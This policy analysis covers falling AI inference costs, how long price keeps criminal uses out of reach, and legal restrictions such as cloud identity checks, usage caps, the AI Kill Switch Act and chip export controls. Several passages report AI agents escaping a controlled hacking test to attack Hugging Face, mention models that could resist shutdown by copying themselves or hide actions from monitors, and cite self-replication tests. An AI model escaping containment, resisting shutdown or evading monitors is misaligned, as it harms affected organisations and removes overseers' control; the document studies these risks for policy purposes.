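Investors may also be subsidising AI prices. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies are making large losses, and that the price curve would probably look flatter if it included those losses. This is a good objection to using closed models' prices as a measure of cost. It is weaker for open-weight models, because a hosting company that didn't develop the model has less reason to sell it at a loss, and the lowest prices for these models still fell 4.6-fold a year on science questions. Even if prices are subsidised, a criminal can use them for as long as the subsidy lasts.

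### The newest abilities cost more

Each level of ability gets cheaper over time, but the best available performance gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a small improvement in the score takes a hundred times more of it, the new top score costs ten times as much as the old one did.

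This extra spending accounts for more of AI's progress on some tasks than on others. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, performance on science questions improved about half as fast, but the rate of improvement on mathematics and software problems changed much less.

Ord thinks this trend could make the arrival of very capable AI less abrupt, because a developer can run only a hundredth as many copies of a model that needs a hundred times more inference per task. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that a developer could usually run millions of copies, and this would reduce that number to tens of thousands. Each copy's work would also cost a hundred times more. Ord expects the first human-level systems to be expensive for this reason, and few employers would replace a worker with a system that cost several times the worker's wage.

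In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord predicts that published weights, like stolen ones, would matter less. He also told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the days when ordinary customers could use the same AI as the rich were over. OpenAI was then introducing a subscription that cost ten times as much as its usual one.

The argument depends on when the extra inference happens. A company can have a model reason at length each time a customer asks a question, which Ord calls inference at deployment. Or it can have the model reason at length during training, then teach a new model to give the resulting answers directly. In the second case, the company pays for the long reasoning once, and customers can then get most of the benefit cheaply.

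Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* draws its evidence from the first reasoning models. Their additional training made them better even when they wrote no more than before. But it also let them make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one comparison, and this raised their scores far more. For those models at least, most of the gain came from longer reasoning, which users had to pay for with every answer.

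Ord has also asked whether agents are getting more expensive to employ. The length of task they can complete has grown very quickly, but if a ten-hour task costs a hundred times as much as a one-hour task, it costs ten times as much per hour. AISI's figures from July suggest that the cost per hour does rise with task length. If an agent uses about a million tokens for an hour of human work and a billion for a 40-hour week, the longer task takes 25 million tokens per hour of human work, 25 times as many. Much of that is rereading earlier text, which is cheaper than writing, so the cost per hour probably rises by less than 25 times.

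### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepts much of this but thinks prices fall too quickly for it to matter for long. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), he agrees that AI companies' use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error, leads to more inference, but he says the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in a year and $500 to $2,000 in two.

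The two positions are compatible, because Ord is mostly describing the first months of an ability and Denain is describing what happens afterwards. Suppose the best model costs $1,000 per task this year, and that each year the cost of the best performance triples while any given ability becomes ten times cheaper. Next year's best model then costs $3,000 per task, but this year's ability costs $100. A year later, the newest ability costs $9,000 and today's costs $10. Few people can afford the newest ability in any given year, but each ability soon becomes much cheaper.

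The number of copies a company can run recovers in a similar way. If a model needs a hundred times as much inference, the company can run only a hundredth as many copies until it gets more chips and more efficient models. Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's capacity to run a fixed model had grown about 3.4-fold a year. If better models and software added a further 3.2-fold gain each year, capacity would grow nearly elevenfold a year and make up the hundredfold loss in just under two years. That delay might be valuable if it came just before AI systems began to replace whole professions, but it isn't much time to pass and enforce new laws.

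Expensive tests can give some warning of what AI systems will soon do cheaply. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes how testing is made difficult by two trends: models do better when more is spent on running them, and the cost of any given result falls rapidly. A government laboratory that spends $100,000 testing a model may be seeing what a small criminal group could do fairly soon for a few thousand dollars.

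### How to calculate the delay

Suppose a harmful use costs C today, the person who wants it would pay at most B, and the price falls by a factor of g each year. After T years the price is C/gᵀ. The cost barrier ends when that price has fallen to B, which means that gᵀ = C/B. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

A project like the HAWK attack costs about $100,000. The price would have to fall a hundredfold before somebody with $1,000 could afford it. That takes 1.8 years if the price falls 13-fold a year and 4.2 years if it falls threefold a year. The table shows the time in years for other cases.

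| How far the price must fall (C/B) | g = 1.7 | g = 3 | g = 5 | g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 100-fold | 8.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 13.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

The budget matters less than the rate of decline. At g = 13, somebody with ten times as much money gets access only 11 months earlier. Researchers also disagree most about the rate. If Zhu's 1.7-fold were the right rate for the cheapest usable model, expensive inference would be a serious protection, lasting nearly nine years in the hundredfold case. The same calculation with the 90% interval for better models and software alone gives 2.4 to 10.7 years.

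Most of the crimes in the earlier examples are much closer to being affordable. The romance scam in which the model reread the full conversation history cost about $922 per target and brought in $250. To break even, its cost has to fall only 3.7-fold, which would take six months at g = 13 and 14 months at g = 3, even if the scammers never summarised the conversation.

By the same formula, a shortage that permanently doubles the price of inference makes the barrier last ln(2)/ln(g) years longer, which is about three months at g = 13 and nearly eight months at g = 3. The 20% rise in token prices that the chip rents of early 2026 might have caused would add only 26 days at g = 13, or two months at g = 3. If rents fell again before the barrier ended, even that delay would disappear.

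A shortage would have a larger effect if it slowed the yearly decline in cost. Suppose chips normally contribute a 1.4-fold yearly saving and this stops completely. A 13-fold yearly decline then becomes about ninefold, and the hundredfold barrier lasts 2.1 years instead of 1.8. If costs normally fall threefold a year, the delay is longer because chips account for more of the decline. The rate drops to about 2.1-fold, and the barrier lasts just over six years instead of 4.2. But hardware savings would have to stop for all six years, and supply forecasts suggest the shortage could ease around the end of 2027.

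### When the rate changes

The formula assumes that g is constant, but the Epoch AI study found that it falls as an ability gets older. If the quarterly price drop shrinks steadily from 66% to 32% over an ability's first two years, a new ability becomes a hundred times cheaper in about a year and a half. The price of a two-year-old ability would take three years to fall by the same factor at its current rate, and longer if the decline kept slowing. A new ability may therefore come within a small gang's budget sooner than the average rate suggests. But if a crime is still far too expensive two years after a model first managed it, criminals may have to wait quite a while longer.

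Steep drops like the one on FrontierMath make it harder to plan defences with the formula. Suppose a government expects a barrier to last two years, but the whole fall in price comes with one new model after eight months. The average over the two years might still match the prediction, but the government would have lost 16 months of preparation.

### Long tasks

Prices for long agent tasks may not fall as fast as prices for exam questions. In the MIT study by Gundlach and colleagues, the benchmark closest to agent work was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. The cost of reaching a given score fell an estimated 4.7-fold a year, but the estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to an annual rise of nearly 50%.

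Small differences in reliability can also greatly raise the cost of a long task. Suppose two models get about the same score on a benchmark, but on a real task one makes a mistake that causes the attempt to fail in 1% of steps and the other in 3%. If the task has 100 steps, the first model succeeds 37% of the time and the second 5%, so the second needs nearly eight times as many attempts per success. Even if each attempt costs a thirteenth as much, the second model's cost per success is still more than half the first's.

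Models may also have seen some of the benchmark questions in training, which would make a cheap model look more capable than it is. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks used to compare older and newer models, and six showed a possible sign of this. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated price decline from 40% a year to 29%, with an uncertainty range that included no decline. This is a reason to doubt that exam scores give an exact price for real work, but it doesn't show that the 13-fold estimate is wrong by a similar amount, because that estimate uses a different method.

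However, the few repeated measurements of long hacking tasks show costs falling quickly. The cost of the Zero Energy intrusion fell by a factor of 2.6 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One pair of models can't establish a yearly rate, but if costs fell threefold a year (g = 3), a fall of that size would take more than ten months.

### Abilities that arrive cheap

The formula doesn't predict when an ability will first appear. Price is irrelevant until a model can do the task, and by then it may already be below what a criminal would pay. For the Zero Energy intrusion, with C = $168 and a criminal willing to spend up to $10,000, T is minus 1.6 years for g = 13, which means that cost was already no barrier.

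How much a new ability costs at first probably depends on where it comes from. OpenAI's o3 solved ARC-AGI puzzles by reasoning at enormous length, so each puzzle cost $3,000. An ability that comes mainly from better training is available at the new model's ordinary price from the first day. Ord's cost barrier can therefore protect people only from abilities that depend on long reasoning, and nobody can reliably predict whether the next dangerous ability will be one of them.

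Even after the price has fallen, a criminal refused by closed models may have to wait for an open-weight model that can do the same work. In hacking, open-weight models lag by about six to seven months. For the $168 intrusion, that wait is likely to last longer than any cost barrier. A criminal with a budget of $1,000 for a $100,000 project would still be unable to afford it when the open-weight model came out, and at g = 13 would have to wait more than another year.

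## Laws and rules that would restrict access to inference

Price stops limiting access to inference once it falls far enough, but a government can keep a legal restriction for as long as it wants. A legal restriction can also be selective. When a shortage doubles the price of inference, a hospital and an extortionist both pay double, and the extortionist may find it easier to afford. Without raising the price, a law could require providers to refuse customers who won't identify themselves, or to block a particular use. Companies can restrict access without a law, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but any of them can lift its restrictions when a competitor offers more.

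### Identity checks by cloud companies

The American government has considered requiring cloud companies that rent out servers to identify their customers, as banks must before opening an account. Such requirements are usually called know-your-customer (KYC) rules. An executive order from January 2021 told the Commerce Department to propose one for foreign customers, and the department did so three years later. According to the National Law Review, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to identify their customers, and the department could bar certain foreigners, or people in certain places, from using the services. The companies would also have to report any foreigner they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*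 (2024), and the department doesn't seem to have finalised it since.

The reporting duty covers training, so it would miss most harms that depend on inference. A foreign gang that rented eight H100s to run an open-weight model would have to give the cloud company a name, but the company wouldn't have to report what the gang did with the chips.

Identity checks are a bigger obstacle for a self-copying AI than for a gang. Every model in AISI's RepliBench tests failed a simple identity check, although those models are now old. A gang can pay somebody to open an account, or steal one whose owner has already passed the check. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called know-your-customer (KYC) rules costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective against large-scale abuse of cloud services. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for the checks, but the trade in stolen accounts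 supports its claim that the rules are ineffective against such abuse.

### Limits on each customer's use

A government could also cap how many tokens or agents each customer may use. No country seems to have such a law. A cap on agents would be hard to enforce, because a provider sees only requests and can't easily tell whether they come from one fast agent or several slow ones. The law would probably have to limit tokens per day or simultaneous requests instead.

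Suppose the cap is 10 million tokens a day for each verified customer. The million fraudulent conversations in the earlier example use 10 billion tokens, so a ring with 50 stolen accounts would need 20 days to run them. Someone seeking weapons advice with 100 long questions a day would use only 2.2 million tokens and stay well under the cap. But a coding agent that made two requests a minute, with 25,000 tokens in each, would reach it after three hours and 20 minutes (later, if cached text didn't count). A cap low enough to delay the fraud by a few weeks would therefore interrupt many programmers every day.

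A much looser cap could still hinder very large operations. If each customer could run 100 agents, a campaign with 10,000 agents would need 100 identities. Few individuals would want to run more than 100 agents, but large companies would need exemptions, which would make their accounts more attractive to steal.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It doesn't appear to have become law. The Act would require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down, cut off its users, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model's inference or reducing the compute available to it. This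 is fairly close to a legal usage cap, but it is meant for emergencies and would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk.

The bill covers a company if it sells access to a model developed with more than $100 million of computing power and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. If the department determined that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a shutdown or a lesser step. Such incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could appeal, but asking the department to reconsider wouldn't suspend the order.

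A chip shortage would change which models the bill covers, because its $100 million threshold is measured at the market price of cloud computing. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70 per H100-hour, $100 million buys 59 million hours, but at the March 2026 rent of $2.35 it buys 43 million. The rise in rents would therefore have reduced the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold by 28%, bringing more models under the bill. If rents fell, some models near the threshold would no longer be covered, unless the department lowered it in one of the bill's required annual updates.

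The bill might not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes, the bill's definition of an incident leaves out anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test. Arguably, that exclusion wouldn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had escaped. It also isn't clear that the bill would cover the experimental model behind most of the attack, since an unreleased model earns no revenue. In any case, the department couldn't have sent OpenAI an order until somebody knew whose agents they were, and OpenAI worked that out a week after the attack ended.

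Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises another objection, that a capable model may resist being switched off, for instance by copying itself elsewhere. A company can't switch off a copy on someone else's machine by cutting the power to its own servers.

### Export controls on rented chips

American export controls restrict where companies can send advanced chips. Until November 2026, they generally didn't restrict who could use those chips over the internet, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). A Chinese company that wasn't allowed to import the chips could therefore rent them from a data centre in Southeast Asia.

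The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use directly. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act (2026)* reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. *IAPS's Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from a policy institute that supports the bill, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

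In November the department acted without the new law by attaching conditions to chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence before shipping advanced chips abroad if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule is mainly about training, but the bureau says it also wants to stop those companies from running advanced models. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

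Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Just over four GB200 racks would provide that much computing power and, by Epoch AI's estimate, could run about 15,000 agents on Kimi K2.6 with 25,000 tokens per request.

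A Chinese company could therefore run a campaign of 10,000 such agents on foreign chips without crossing the threshold, if the data centre had no other customers of this kind. A campaign of 100,000 agents would need about 28 racks, but the company might stay under the threshold by renting four in each of seven unconnected data centres. Splitting a large training run this way would be very difficult, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but agents can work independently.

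The Commerce Department has also loosened some controls. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the bureau's presumption that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China. Under the new policy, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half its shipments to American users, and buyers have to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. In March, the department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

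### How inference weakens compute-based rules

The seven data centres illustrate a wider problem that Ord described in the 2025 report for GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Training a leading model takes a huge, tightly connected data centre, which a government can find and watch. Inference can run in many smaller data centres, and many more companies can supply it. Ord therefore expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective as more of AI's performance comes from inference.

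The same shift weakens rules based on how much computing went into training. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. If its ordinary answers cost one cent each, the improved answers would cost $100 each. That is too much for someone running a million fraudulent conversations, but someone who needs ten good answers about a weapon could afford it. A training threshold could therefore miss a model that is dangerous only in the hands of a few determined users.

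Ord doesn't want to abandon the thresholds, since extra inference stops helping at some point and the most capable models will probably still be the ones with the most training. One option is to add a lower threshold for models that developers have prepared for long reasoning, though this would make the rules more complicated. Another is to test what a model can do with a large inference budget and regulate it based on the results. The EU's AI Act allows regulators to do that, but SB 53 doesn't. AISI's hacking tests support the second approach, because a model's measured ability depended heavily on how many tokens it could use.

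If companies use the extra inference during training instead, limits on customers may not restrict the resulting abilities. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by repeatedly searching many moves ahead and then training itself to pick the same moves without the search. After 29 million games, it could play at professional level with no search. Nobody has shown that this works as well for language models, but if it did, customers could get the benefit with ordinary amounts of inference. Ord also warns that the public might not know how capable a company's best internal model was, since a company's duties under EU law begin only when it puts the model on the market.

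### Who gets a dangerous ability first

Falling costs undermine fixed thresholds too. According to Pilz and colleagues, cheaper training lets more people afford a model with a given ability (the access effect) and gives anyone who keeps spending the same amount a better model (the performance effect). In one of their examples, training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. If the cost of training language models fell at that rate, then after about 21 months a developer could reproduce a model that took $1 billion of computing to develop for less than the Kill Switch bill's $100 million threshold.

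The same two effects mean that the largest investors usually reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, though they may not discover them before release. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these investors use their lead for defence, for instance by offering tools that detect attacks from weaker models. Even if the attackers' models caught up, the large investors could still run many more copies, or faster ones. A limit on inference that also applied to defenders would reduce this advantage.

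But more copies won't always be enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a weaker model that designs a toxic agent for which even a very capable protein model can't easily find a cure. They think governments may have to intervene in how abilities like that spread.

### A fraud ring, a state and a hobbyist

The effect of each restriction depends on who controls the chips and the model:

| Restriction | Fraud ring with stolen accounts | State with its own data centre | Hobbyist with an open-weight model |
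|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | New accounts are harder to open, stolen ones still work | None | None at home, but apply to rented servers |
| Usage caps | Ring works more slowly or steals more accounts | None | None |
| Duty to throttle or shut down | Provider can suspend accounts it notices | None | None |
| Export controls | None | Fewer new chips | Possible delay to the next open-weight model |

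A provider can act against the fraud ring only if it notices something wrong. The Kill Switch bill would add little, because AI companies already suspend accounts that break the law. If they became very good at suspending these accounts, the ring could switch to a small open-weight model running on gaming graphics cards. Ten cards could generate the million conversations in about a month.

Export controls are the only one of these restrictions that affects the state, and they don't stop it from using the chips it already has, which become more useful as models and software improve. If that improvement is 3.2-fold a year, as the MIT researchers estimated for science questions, a data centre that can run 10,000 agents this year could run 32,000 equally capable ones next year on the same hardware.

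None of the restrictions applies to the hobbyist's own machine. The Kill Switch bill exempts non-commercial use, and the developer couldn't switch off a downloaded copy anyway. But the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the November rule could make it harder for those companies to rent chips for training. If that increased open-weight models' lag in hacking ability from six or seven months to a year, everyone who depends on these models would wait about five months longer. The rule is only weeks old, so there is no evidence yet that it will increase the lag.

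### How much time a restriction could buy

The best argument for restrictions is that rules for a few companies could cover a large share of the world's inference, and even a temporary delay can be useful. A handful of companies run the best closed models, and in 2026 most new chips went to large customers on long contracts. Small rentals are much harder to cover, and a criminal needs only a server or two.

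The formula for cost barriers implies that a rule making inference ten times more expensive for criminals alone would delay them by about 11 months if prices fall 13-fold a year, or 25 months if prices fall threefold. That is much longer than the few weeks or months the 2026 shortage might have added. But criminals can buy stolen access at 70% to 90% off, so identity checks would first have to raise the price of stolen access to that of legitimate access.

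Restrictions on closed models also stop helping once an open-weight model can do the same thing. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in November, and if the usual lag in hacking holds, an open-weight model would match it around the middle of 2027. Defenders can repair a lot of software in half a year, provided they have access to a good model during that time.

### Costs for everyone else

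Identity checks would affect many more honest people than criminals. If a check wrongly rejected 1% of honest customers, a service with 100 million users would shut out a million of them. The checks would also leave someone holding a very large collection of identity documents. Anthropic's policy is narrower. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that from July the company could ask for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a facial geometry template, but only from a small group of people appealing after it flagged their accounts.

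Rules that restrict inference by purpose can block defenders, because an investigator's request may contain the same attack code as a criminal's. That is why Hugging Face had to analyse the July attack with a Chinese open-weight model. Honest users may switch to less regulated suppliers for the same reason, and American restrictions would then cover less of the market.

Identity checks can sometimes reduce this problem. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, so its security team may not have to look for a Chinese model during the next attack. To get the same access, a small hospital would need to apply before it was attacked, and would probably need someone on its staff who knew about the programme.
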